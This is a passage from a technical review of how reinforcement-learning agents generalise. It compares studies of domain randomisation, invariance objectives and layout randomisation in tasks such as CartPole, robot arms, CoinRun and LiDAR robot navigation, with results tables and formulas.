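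The separation also appeared when the training colours came from two distant corners of the cube, with red, green and blue values either all below 0.2 (dark backgrounds) or all above 0.8 (light backgrounds). The randomised agent's representations of dark and light backgrounds were clearly apart on the map, while the regularised agent represented them similarly.

Such maps are weak evidence by themselves, because t-SNE can produce different arrangements from the same data and exaggerate the gaps between groups. The researchers therefore also measured how much the network's estimate of future reward varied when only the background changed; an invariant network's estimate would stay the same.

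| Agent | Standard deviation of the estimate across backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10.1 |
| Randomised | 6.2 |
| Regularised | 3.7 |

Randomisation reduced the variation by about 39% compared with training on white alone, and the penalty reduced it by about 63%. The randomised agent was therefore less sensitive to colour, but still far from invariant. Some of the difference may come from unfinished learning, since all the agents had the same number of steps and the randomised one had a harder task.

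Slaoui and colleagues trained randomised and regularised agents on half the colour cube, then tested them on greys darker than any they had seen. Both kinds of agent did badly. The regularisation penalty makes the features similar only for the colours in the recoloured copies.

In CarRacing, where the agent steers a car around a track, part of the background could take any colour. The randomised agent failed to learn the task, as did an agent that trained only on the backgrounds where its score was below average. The regularised agent learned to drive and coped with a wide range of backgrounds, and a stronger penalty improved its scores on new backgrounds. The experiment shows that broad randomisation can prevent learning, but not how a randomised agent that had learned to drive would represent colour.

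The researchers also tried penalising differences in the network's outputs instead of its features. In CartPole, a strong penalty of this kind made scores more consistent across colours but interfered with learning the task. Penalising differences in the last hidden layer's features avoided this problem, probably because only the reward then trains the final layer, which can still learn the best action for each set of features.

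### Robot arms

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They trained agents to move one of two simulated robot arms, the Fetch or the Jaco, to a randomly placed target. Every agent saw the scene through a camera, and half also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. Half trained with the simulator's standard colours. For the other half, the colours and textures of everything but the target changed at the start of each episode and again at every time step. They trained five agents for each combination of arm, inputs and colour condition, 40 in total.

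The researchers then recorded each network's activity in a range of test conditions, such as a reflective table, dim light or an extra object, and measured how much the features from different conditions overlapped, which they call "entanglement". A high score means that the features differ little between visual conditions. Elsewhere in machine learning, "entangled" features are ones that mix several properties together, which is usually undesirable. The score compares how close each data point is to points from its own condition with how close it is to points from all conditions. It is near zero if every condition forms its own cluster, and about ln k if k equally common conditions are perfectly mixed.

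| Agent | First layer, standard training | First layer, randomised | Memory layer, standard training | Memory layer, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Jaco, camera and joints | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.37 |

Randomisation increased the overlap in every row, in both the first layer and the memory layer near the end of the network. For every kind of agent, the overlap was greater in the memory layer, so a network can encode colour in its early layers and lose most of it later. But the features were not fully invariant. Perfect mixing of seven conditions, roughly the number that Dai and colleagues plotted, would give a score of about 1.9, and the scores were lower.

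Randomisation also changed the filters in the early layers. Agents with standard training developed simple, colourful filters, and in the Fetch agents many responded to red, the colour of the target ball. Randomised agents developed filters with more spatial structure, including high-contrast ones that responded to edges. This may explain why they were less easily confused by a red cube about the size of the ball. With the cube in the scene, Jaco agents with joint information succeeded 97% of the time after randomised training and 26% after standard training.

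The improvement did not extend to every visual change. Under dim light, the same kind of randomised Jaco agent succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 59% for one with standard training. The randomised training had varied colours and textures but not lighting. On the researchers' maps of the features, images with dim light or random noise overlapped least with normal images.

Overlapping features can also be a sign of failure. When Dai and colleagues moved the camera 20 cm sideways, the Jaco agents' features mostly stayed close to the normal ones, but the success rate of the randomised agents with joint information fell from 99% to 36%. A new camera position changes where the target appears in the picture, so a network that responds the same way as before may send the arm to the wrong place. This is why the definition of an invariant representation also requires different states to have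 different features.

After randomised training, the Jaco agents without joint information reached the target almost every time with random colours, but only 65% of the time with the simulator's plain standard colours. Changing the colours only once per episode did not remove this gap. Dai and colleagues conclude that an agent can overfit to randomised pictures, even when simpler pictures seem to lie within the training range. These Jaco agents also had the smallest increase in overlap in the memory layer, from 0.68 to 0.73.

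Some of the randomised agents' robustness may come from memory instead of invariant features. Dai and colleagues replaced the contents of the memory layer with constant average values. The success rate of camera-only Fetch agents then fell from 98% to 66% if they had trained with randomisation, but only from 100% to 99% if they had not. Perhaps randomised agents combine evidence from several images when a single one is hard to interpret, but the experiment does not show what the network stores in its memory.

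The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Dai and colleagues compared randomised agents with agents that had seen only one appearance, and found that randomisation made the features more similar across conditions. The smaller variation in value estimates in CartPole is consistent with this. Slaoui and colleagues emphasised the comparison with an agent trained specifically to have similar features, and the randomised agent's features were, as expected, less similar than that agent's.

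### Can the network tell which level it is in?

These experiments changed appearance and looked for changes in the features. For random layouts, this test doesn't work, because the features ought to change when a wall moves. But researchers can still measure the level information, or how much the features reveal about the current training level:

I(Z;L) = H(L) − H(L|Z)

H(L) is the uncertainty about the level before seeing the features Z, and H(L|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For 200 equally frequent levels, H(L) is ln 200, or 5.3 nats. If the features typically narrow these down to ten equally likely candidates, H(L|Z) is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the level information is the difference, 3 nats.

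Garcin and colleagues use this quantity in a bound on the generalisation gap:

gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) · I(Z;L) )

|L| is the number of training levels, and D is the width of the range of possible returns. If returns lie between −10 and 10, D is 20. With level information of 3 nats, the bound is √(800/200 × 3), or about 3.5, for 200 levels, and about 1.1 for 2,000 levels. Ten times as many levels therefore reduce the bound by a factor of about 3.2, provided that the level information stays the same.

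These figures are not a reliable guarantee for a trained network, however. Suppose an agent works like a lookup table, scoring 10 in each of its 200 training levels and 0 everywhere else. Its gap is 10, but its level information cannot exceed 5.3 nats, so the formula limits the gap to 4.6. The formula fails here because it uses a different kind of information from the theory behind it. The bound goes back to *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which adapted a result about supervised learning. In that result, the information is what can be learned about the entire training set from the finished model. A lookup table contains far more information about its 200 levels than is needed to identify the current one.

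Level information is a more convincing indicator. Across all the Procgen games and several ways of choosing training levels, Garcin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between level information and the generalisation gap. They could also reduce level information by changing how often the agent practised each level. The accuracy of the level classifier described earlier was 49% when the agent practised all levels equally. It fell to 35% when the agent practised more on levels where it predicted return poorly, and to 19% when it practised more on levels that were hard to identify from its features. The last method had the smallest generalisation gap but also the lowest scores in new levels, because it interfered with learning the games.

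### Why some level information is unavoidable

The assembly-line example showed why even an agent that has memorised nothing can have some level information. Suppose a mouse's features have only two values, "go left" and "go right", and there are two equally common mazes. Left is the right choice 80% of the time in the first maze and 20% of the time in the second. Someone who sees "go left" and guesses the first maze will therefore be right 80% of the time. This amounts to 0.19 nats of level information, even though the mouse needs both values to choose well.

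Garcin and colleagues prove more generally that level information is above zero whenever some feature value is more common in one level than in the training set as a whole. It is zero only if every feature value is equally common in every level, which is usually impossible when levels require different actions.

Predicting return requires more information about the level than choosing an action does. Many reinforcement-learning agents have two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the future return and helps to train the actor. A mouse looking for cheese may need to turn left now in two different mazes, but the cheese may be three squares away in one and 20 in the other. The actor can treat the two situations alike, but the critic has to distinguish them. If both parts share one set of features, training the critic can make those features encode details of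 particular levels.

Garcin and colleagues tested this by training agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. In some agents, the actor, which chooses actions, shared features with the critic, which predicts future reward. In others, each had its own features. The researchers estimated how much information the features held about which level the agent was in, by comparing each point with its nearest neighbours across 4,096 time steps per agent. With PPO, a standard training algorithm, separating the features reduced this information by 20% in the actor and raised it by 35% in the critic. Agents with separate features also scored higher on both training and new levels, even when the shared networks had four times as many parameters.

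The effect on the actor did not appear in the two other algorithms tested. The table shows how much of the level information in the pictures remained in the actor's features.

| Algorithm | Shared features | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| PPG | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| DCPG | 77.6% | 76.4% |

PPG and DCPG periodically train the actor's features to predict return as well, which puts level information back into them. Yet both did better than PPO with shared features. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the large and varied batches of experience these algorithms use for this training, which help the actor learn facts about return that hold in many levels. An actor can therefore retain more level information and still generalise better if it also learns more that is useful across levels.

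Data augmentation, which randomly changes the images, had little effect on how much level information the PPO actor retained. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor retained 54.3% with augmentation and 52.3% without it, a difference within the measurement error. But scores improved in both training and new levels. An agent can recognise a level by its background or by its walls, and the measure includes both, so the agent could rely less on one and more on the other without changing the total.

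### Varied levels and readable features

Researchers have also looked for features with a recognisable meaning. A 2020 study examined a network that had played CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps, with a new level generated for every episode. The researchers searched the third of its five convolutional layers for groups of neurons that were active together, then looked at which parts of the picture activated each group. Some groups responded to coins, others to saws, enemies or the edges of platforms, wherever these appeared. In that sense, the groups were invariant to the level's layout.

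To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights to make it blind to saws. It then failed 12.8% of levels by running into a saw, compared with 0.4% before, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Making the saws completely invisible raised saw failures to 32%, so the edit must have left the network with other ways of detecting them.

Its features also depended partly on the scenery. In one level, the network treated a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step.

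When the researchers trained a network on only 100 levels, they found few meaningful features. The network seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each level from irrelevant background objects. They therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network tends to develop understandable features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or the rules of the game, if and only if its training environments vary enough at that level.

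To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then separately judged how understandable eight features of each network were, without being told how many levels the network had trained on. The table shows the averages.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
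| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The share of features judged understandable and the success rate in new levels both rose sharply as the number of training levels increased from 1,000 to 10,000. This supports the hypothesis that learning general skills and learning meaningful features go together, though the researchers called it "highly unproven". The judgements were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as understandable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess the size of the training set from the network's behaviour, and they stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear.

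The "level of abstraction" in the hypothesis matters because CoinRun varies some things much more than others. The generator rearranges objects in countless ways but draws them from a small set of images. Accordingly, the researchers found meaningful features for objects, but the earlier layers seemed to rely mostly on memorised colour patterns, so randomising the layout had not taught the network general low-level visual features.

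The researchers retrained the network with newly generated images for the objects, and separately with noise in the pictures, but neither change solved this. When they used a standard method to adjust an artificial picture until it strongly activated a chosen neuron, they still got only shapeless clouds of colour. They suggest that CoinRun is so visually simple that a network can succeed by recognising small arrangements of pixels. If so, visual variety produces general features only when the task also requires them.

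### When do features merge?

Training for reward favours merging two internal codes only when keeping them separate is a disadvantage. With two backgrounds, a large network can easily learn a code for each, and both may work equally well. With thousands of backgrounds, the network gets little practice on each one, so separate codes would be hard to learn. Shared features then have an advantage because the network can improve them in every episode. The same applies to layouts. A network can memorise 100 CoinRun levels, but a coin detector is more useful when the levels never repeat.

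The spacing of the variations probably matters too. Slaoui and colleagues used dark and light backgrounds with a wide gap between them, so a network could easily tell them apart and treat them separately. Dai and colleagues changed every surface except the target at each time step, which left no stable background for the network to represent. But the two studies also differed in their tasks, networks and training algorithms, and neither tested the effect of spacing by itself.

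A network is most likely to represent the same state differently under different appearances when it can easily distinguish them and loses no reward by treating them differently, or when it is tested outside the training range. More randomisation of the same kind may not change this. A designer who needs invariant features has to measure whether they are invariant, and may have to train for similarity explicitly.

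## Does it help to train for invariance directly?

With plain randomisation, a network has to learn both what to do and what to ignore from the reward. Researchers have tried to separate the two by disturbing the network's input or features, by training its visual layers in advance, or, as Slaoui and colleagues did, by penalising differences in how it responds to equivalent observations. Most of these methods beat plain randomisation or ordinary training in their authors' tests, but that penalty is not always responsible for the improvement.

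A maze experiment shows why randomisation alone might not be enough. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) trained agents in CRLMaze, a 3D maze where the agent earns points at green columns and loses points for touching lanterns and for taking time. One agent trained with a single set of textures. Another trained with 56 combinations of textures and needed twice as many episodes to finish learning. A third trained with the single set but also had to identify how far a picture had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The table gives average scores after a change to one part of the maze.

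| What changed | One set of textures | 56 combinations | One set, with rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −380 | −260 | −206 |
| Floor | −320 | −438 | −294 |
| Ceiling | −171 | −400 | 128 |
| Lights | −30 | −310 | −84 |

The randomised agent beat the ordinary one only on new walls, and the standard errors there were larger than the difference. The agent with the rotation task beat the randomised one in all four tests, although it had seen only one set of textures. The scores varied a lot between runs, and 56 combinations may be too few. Still, the result suggests that an extra training task can improve an agent's visual features more than modest variety does.

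### Disturbing the input

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, put an extra layer between the picture and the agent's network. This layer is a small filter with random weights, and the training program redraws them at every iteration. Each draw changes the colours and textures but keeps the arrangement of objects. One time in ten the picture passes through unchanged, because training only on distorted pictures can be too difficult. Training minimises

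policy loss on f(s) + β · ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖²

Here s is the original picture, f(s) is the distorted one, and h is the output of the last hidden layer. The second term, called feature matching, compares each distorted picture with its original rather than with another distorted version. In tests, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random draws.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level and then tested them on the same level with new backgrounds. They also measured how well the agents' features matched between backgrounds. They took a frame from one run, found the frame with the most similar features in a run with a different background, and then found that frame's closest match in the first run. The starting frame counted as aligned if this last match was within one step of it.

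| Agent | Success with new backgrounds | Aligned frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 18.9% |
| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 43.1% | 32.2% |
| Random layer | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| Random layer and feature matching | 78.1% | 67.8% |

The random layer produced almost all of the improvement. Feature matching added 1.4 percentage points to the success rate, which is less than the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that strong randomisation helps, but weak evidence that feature matching does.

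A comparison with ordinary domain randomisation has a similar problem. In a 3D maze game, agents trained with 16 combinations of wall and floor textures averaged 218 points with new textures, while agents trained on one combination with the random layer and feature matching averaged 358. But the random layer produced a new appearance at every iteration, so these agents had seen far more than 16 appearances.

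Distorting colours can also remove information that the task needs. Lee and colleagues expect their method to fail if an agent must collect some objects and avoid others that differ only in colour. An agent should still be able to match a red key to a red door, because the filter changes both colours in the same way.

### Disturbing the features

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, add noise to an agent's features instead of changing its images. They first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of features varies most, to examine how the features change when the scenery does. In a simple platform game, new backgrounds mostly moved the features in directions in which they had already varied a lot during training. The ten main directions, out of 256, accounted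 for 87.5% of the squared shift in the average features. The later layers therefore received features that varied in familiar directions but took values that had been rare in training.

The method prepares the later layers for such values by adding noise along the main directions during training:

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

In this formula, z is the list of features, vᵢ is a main direction, λᵢ is the variance of the training features along it, and εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The strength pᵢ sets the size of the noise relative to the features' standard deviation along vᵢ. If that standard deviation is 2 and pᵢ is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8. The program recalculates the directions regularly, because the features change as the network learns.

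In the platform game, the noise raised the agent's best average return by up to 20%. In five Procgen games, agents with the noise finished with higher scores and smaller generalisation gaps than the same agents without it. They did not beat every other method, and in Heist a method that trains features by comparing trajectories was clearly better. Zelezetsky and colleagues tuned the strength and timing of the noise for each game, which probably helped.

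The direction of the noise matters. Agents did worse with equal noise in all directions than with no noise. Noise along the main directions can also hide information that the agent needs, since the method does not separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Across the five Procgen games, the best noise strength tended to be lower in games where the policy was more sensitive to changes along the main direction.

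This method lets the features change with the background instead of trying to make them invariant. The later layers learn to cope, much as Stanton's controllers learned to cope with noise in their weights. The method also assumes that new scenery moves the features in familiar directions. That was less true when the researchers inverted all the colours, and the method's advantage shrank.

### Learning to see before learning to act

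Amiranashvili, Argus and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization*, trained the visual layers before reinforcement learning began. Their simulator draws each state twice, once with random textures and a slightly shifted camera, and once with a standard appearance. The method has three steps:

1. The agent takes 100,000 random actions, and the program saves both versions of each picture.
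2. An encoder E compresses the randomised pictures into 50 numbers, and a decoder D tries to draw the standard picture from them. Another network, M, uses the 50 numbers and the agent's action to predict the next 50.
3. The program discards D and M. Reinforcement learning then starts with the trained encoder and continues to adjust it.

The second step minimises

‖D(E(x̃ₜ)) − xₜ‖² + ‖D(M(E(x̃ₜ), aₜ)) − xₜ₊₁‖²

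where x̃ₜ is the randomised input at time t, xₜ is the standard picture and aₜ is the action. The standard picture contains no random textures, so the encoder gains nothing by recording them. Predicting the next picture makes the encoder record movement as well as position.

The researchers tested this on six simulated control tasks with random textures, where the maximum score was about 1,000. They compared it with no pre-training and with contrastive pre-training, which makes the features of matching pictures similar and those of other pictures different. Here, the matching pictures were two randomised versions of the same state. Every agent had 500,000 steps, including pre-training.

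| Task | No pre-training | Contrastive pre-training | Drawing the standard picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 257 | 234 | 565 |
| Cheetah | 179 | 234 | 227 |
| Finger | 286 | 941 | 787 |
| Ball in cup | 874 | 656 | 940 |
| Reacher | 299 | 829 | 896 |
| Walker | 670 | 574 | 799 |
| Average | 428 | 578 | 702 |

Pre-training the encoder to draw the standard picture helped in every task, though each result is an average of only three runs and some varied widely. The results got worse when Amiranashvili and colleagues froze the encoder after pre-training, or when they kept the drawing task during reinforcement learning. Invariance was therefore most useful as a starting point that reinforcement learning could then modify.

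The method also helped a real robot arm stack cubes after training only in simulation. The arm succeeded 60% of the time across six backgrounds, compared with 15% when trained with a method that gradually increased the randomisation. It failed on red, blue and black backgrounds, which resembled the cubes or the gripper. Random actions alone did not reach enough of the important states in this task, so the researchers collected the pictures by starting from points in human demonstrations.

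### Comparing observations by their consequences

An explicit invariance objective can also run alongside reinforcement learning. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, call their version IBIT. It randomises the background and table, and learns to predict rewards and the next features. It then draws two observations at random, i and j, and minimises

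( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |R̂ᵢ − R̂ⱼ| − γ · W(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are their features, R̂ᵢ and R̂ⱼ are the predicted rewards, and W is the Wasserstein distance between P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ, the predictions of the next features under the agent's current policy. The loss is zero when the distance between the features equals the difference between the predicted rewards plus the discounted W. This is a graded version of bisimulation, and it doesn't require a list of matching pictures.

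The mouse's maze shows how the loss can remove colour from the features. Suppose that each square's features with red walls are a distance of 1 from its features with blue walls. The rewards are the same for both colours, and the next square's features are also 1 apart because the colour persists. With γ = 0.9, the target distance is therefore 0.9. Once the features are 0.9 apart, the target falls to 0.81, and so on towards zero. Actual training is less orderly because the network is still learning its predictions.

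In simulated robot tasks, IBIT usually performed better under new appearances than an agent trained with the same random variation but no invariance loss. No method generalised reliably in a window-opening task. On a real robot arm, IBIT reached the target in 8 of 10 attempts and the comparison agent in 5, but this is too few attempts to establish a difference. A variant that also penalised unequal prediction errors between environments succeeded 7 times. Like invariant risk minimisation, this variant requires each observation to be labelled with the environment it came from. Mozifian and colleagues report that such methods are sensitive to their settings.

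### Invariance in imitation learning

Some robots learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained robots this way and added pictures of motionless scenes with varied camera angles, lighting and clutter. These pictures are easy to produce because they require neither realistic physics nor a person to control the robot.

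A small network on top of the visual encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, u. For two pictures of the same state, the loss is ‖u − u′‖². For pictures of different states, it is

max(0, 0.5 − ‖u − u′‖²)

If two different states have a squared distance of 0.2, the penalty is 0.3. It falls to zero once the squared distance reaches 0.5, so it doesn't push them further apart. The penalty stops the network from giving every picture the same numbers.

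Average success was about 40% higher than with imitation alone. In a more controlled comparison, both methods used the same large public collection of robot recordings. From new camera angles, success rose from 20% to 60% at putting a pen in a cup and from 30% to 70% at putting a book in a container.

The similarity loss accounts for only part of these gains. The encoder also learned to find important objects and to work out how the camera had moved between two pictures. Without these extra tasks, average success in new conditions was about 29 percentage points lower. The camera task requires the encoder to keep information about the viewpoint, so its features cannot be fully invariant to viewpoint. The similarity loss applies only to the output of the small network on top of the encoder.

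With ten pictures per state, success from new camera angles still rose from 27% with 100 environments to 43% with 10,000. An invariance loss therefore helps an agent make better use of varied pictures, but the agent still needs that variety.

### Where do matching pairs come from?

Most of these methods need pairs of observations that are known to show the same state.

| Method | How the agent learns to act | What the method needs |
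|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reinforcement | The original of each distorted picture |
| Zelezetsky and colleagues | Reinforcement | No pairs |
| Amiranashvili and colleagues | Reinforcement after pre-training | The standard version of each randomised picture |
| Mozifian and colleagues | Reinforcement | No known pairs, but good predictions of rewards and next features |
| Yang and colleagues | Imitation | Several pictures of each state |

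Pairs are easy to produce for colour because the simulator can keep the mouse on square C3 and repaint the walls. There may be no such pairs for layout, since square C3 might be a dead end in one maze and a junction in another. Giving both the same features would then remove information the mouse needs.

IBIT's loss can compare observations from different mazes, but it may group the wrong ones together. Suppose the cheese is three steps to the left in one maze and three steps to the right in another. A mouse that takes the best route receives the same rewards at the same times in both. Because the loss depends only on what happens under the current policy, it favours the same features for both positions, even though they require opposite moves. The strict definition of bisimulation avoids this by comparing what happens under every action.

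### Matching states by behaviour

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare actions instead of rewards. Two states from different levels count as similar if the best actions are the same now and in the future. The distance between states x and y is

d(x, y) = TV(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W(next states of x, next states of y)

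The first term is the total variation distance between the best policies' action probabilities. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states, using d as the distance between individual states.

The main example is a game in which the agent must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. The obstacle's position and the height of the floor differ between levels. If the agent is three steps from the right place to jump in both of two levels, the distance between the two states is zero, wherever the obstacles are. If it is three steps away in the first level and two in the second, the best actions differ two steps later, when only the agent in the second level should jump, and three steps later, when only the agent in the first should. With γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.9² + 0.9³, or about 1.54.

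The training method then has four steps:

1. Find good policies for the training levels and record the states they visit.
2. Calculate d between the states of two levels.
3. For each state in one level, choose the closest state in the other as its partner.
4. Train the features with a contrastive loss that makes partners similar and other states different. States that are almost as close as the partner are pushed away less strongly.

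The agent learns its policy from reward or imitation at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues trained on 18 combinations of obstacle position and floor height and tested on the other 268. In the "wide" test, most new levels lay between training levels, while in the "narrow" test the agent had to go beyond their range. The table shows the percentage of new levels solved, averaged over 100 runs.

| Training method | Wide | Narrow | Random selection |
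|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour matching only | 33.6% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| Random filter only | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| Random filter and reward-based matching | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| Random filter and behaviour matching | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

The random filter distorts the pictures in the same way as Lee's extra layer. Adding behaviour matching improved all three results, while matching by reward made them worse. This is much stronger evidence for an explicit similarity objective than Lee's experiment, where the random layer produced almost all the improvement. But behaviour matching was weak without the filter, so it complemented random variation rather than replacing it.

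It also partly solves the problem of matching layouts, because the agent can match states even when the obstacle has moved, without a list of equivalent positions. However, someone must first find good policies for the training levels. Moving one obstacle is also a much simpler change than switching to a new maze, and none of the paper's three benchmarks is a maze.

A theorem from the same paper shows why mazes could be difficult. Suppose an agent in a new level copies the best action from the most similar state in a known one. The discounted total difference between its actions and the best ones is then at most

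(1 + γ) / (1 − γ) · d

where d is the distance between the starting state and its closest match. If d is zero, the copied policy is optimal. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 19d, but the total difference can never exceed 10, so the bound is useful only if d is below about 0.53. One different move within the next six steps is enough to exceed this, since 0.9⁶ is 0.531. Squares next to the cheese are easy to match across mazes, but a mouse that is 20 moves away may find no other maze with a similar enough route.

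Features can also become aligned without an objective that matches them across environments. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) trained agents across many environments to work out each new one from recent experience. When the agents had seen little of an environment, their features were much the same for every location. As they saw more, the features for the same location in different environments became more alike than the features for different locations, even though the observations differed between environments. But these environments shared an underlying map, so each location had a counterpart in the others, which may not be true of randomly generated mazes.

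## Does randomising layout teach agents to handle new layouts?

An agent cannot ignore walls as it can ignore their colour, so randomising layout should instead teach it rules that work in any arrangement, such as how to steer through a gap. Experiments suggest that it does, but agents still struggle with kinds of layout they did not train on and with routes that require planning far ahead.

Some rules should carry over to new layouts more easily than others. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid maze. Each square is open or closed on each of its four sides, which makes 16 combinations. A single large maze can contain nearly all of them, so the mouse can soon learn not to walk into walls. But which opening leads to the cheese can depend on the whole layout, and a 10 × 10 maze has 180 places for an inner wall, which allows more than 10⁵⁴ layouts. The mouse cannot memorise an answer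 for each one.

### Four kinds of map

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained simulated robots to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The robots sense their surroundings with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. LiDAR distances contain no colour or texture, so the maps differed only in layout. Four programs generated them:

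- The sparse generator scatters circles and polygons of random sizes across an open area.
- The maze generator builds a grid maze with exactly one route between any two squares, then removes some walls at random to create loops.
- The graph generator connects random points with corridors that meet at irregular angles.
- The tile-based generator fits tiles together according to rules about which ones may be neighbours. Its four settings produce scattered obstacles, labyrinths, warehouses and caverns.

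Every map has a route wide enough for the robot. The policy receives 1,200 laser distances, the direction and distance of the goal, the robot's speed and last command, and the two previous sets of readings. It earns reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal and for reaching it, and loses reward for collisions and for passing too close to obstacles.

The researchers trained a specialist policy on each generator and a fifth policy on all four. The fifth policy's training maps came from each generator equally often, whereas methods that choose mazes by regret favour those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They trained each policy for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps, and repeated the training three times. They then tested every policy on 1,000 new maps from each generator. A run failed if the robot hit something or did not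 reach the goal within 51 seconds. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Training maps | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile-based | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tile-based | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

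The combined policy had the highest average. It beat the specialists on maze and graph maps and trailed them by less than half a percentage point on the other two kinds, although each kind made up only about a quarter of its training.

However, the 91.5% average does not show that the combined policy can handle new kinds of layout, because its test maps, though new, came from the same four generators as its training maps. The specialists' results are better evidence, because each specialist was also tested on three kinds of map it had not trained on. On those maps, the sparse specialist averaged 34.5%, the maze specialist 64.0%, the graph specialist 75.0% and the tile-based specialist 83.7%. A more direct test would be to train a policy on three generators and test it on the fourth, but Jestel and colleagues did not do this.

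*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) also found that the kind of layout matters. Agents trained on one layout succeeded 34.3% of the time. Adding a second, structurally different layout raised this to 57.9% with the same amount of training, but agents trained on the first layout and several conflict-heavy ones succeeded only 9.7% of the time. The researchers caution that they would need to repeat the training from different starting points to draw broader conclusions.

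### Why transfer works better in one direction

The agent trained only on sparse maps succeeded on 99.5% of sparse maps but 3.3% of mazes, whereas the agent trained only on mazes still succeeded on 84.6% of sparse maps.

On sparse maps, a robot can almost always drive straight towards the goal and swerve around obstacles. In a maze, there is usually a wall between the robot and the goal, and the way round it may lead away from the goal at first. The sparse specialist kept heading straight for the goal, colliding in 96.7% of mazes and never running out of time.

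The maze specialist had learned to avoid walls and collided in only 2.8% of mazes. Avoiding walls also helps on sparse maps, which is probably why so much of its performance carried over. But it had also learned to drive in a way that suits corridors. When no walls were near the goal, it tended to overshoot and circle the goal until time ran out. On tile-based maps, which mix open areas, corridors and clutter, it ran out of time in 40.7% of runs, collided in 17.4% and succeeded in 41.9%.

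Training on the hardest maps is not a substitute for training on varied ones. Mazes were the hardest maps for every other policy, but the maze specialist did worse than all of them on sparse and tile-based maps. The tile-based specialist transferred best, perhaps because its training maps included both open spaces and corridors. But it succeeded in only 58.9% of mazes, even though it had trained on tile-based labyrinths.

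### What route planning and memory add

The combined policy failed in 23% of mazes, mostly because it ran out of time. It collided in only 4.2% of them, so it could usually avoid the walls but often could not find its way through.

In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues gave some policies directions from A*, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest route on a map. At each step, these policies received five arrows describing the next 2.5 metres of the route. The researchers also tested adding a memory layer, which can store information from earlier in the run. All four versions trained on all four generators. They earned reward for progress along the A* route instead of in a straight line, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

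| Policy | Success in mazes | Average over all four kinds of map |
|---|---|---|
| No directions or memory | 70.3% | 90.2% |
| Memory | 81.0% | 93.5% |
| Directions | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Directions and memory | 97.0% | 98.3% |

The policy succeeded in nearly every maze when given directions, so training on random maps had taught it to steer well enough to get through, but not which route to take. Memory partly made up for the lack of directions, but did not help a policy that already had them. The policies with memory also trained with different settings, such as longer stretches of experience per update, which may account for part of the difference between the versions.

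If a policy without memory backs out of a dead end and returns to the junction facing the same way, it receives almost the same readings as before. The policy did not choose actions at random in the tests, so it was likely to repeat its mistake, like Ghosh and colleagues' agent that kept naming the same wrong item of clothing. The two extra sets of readings did not help because they covered only the last fifth of a second.

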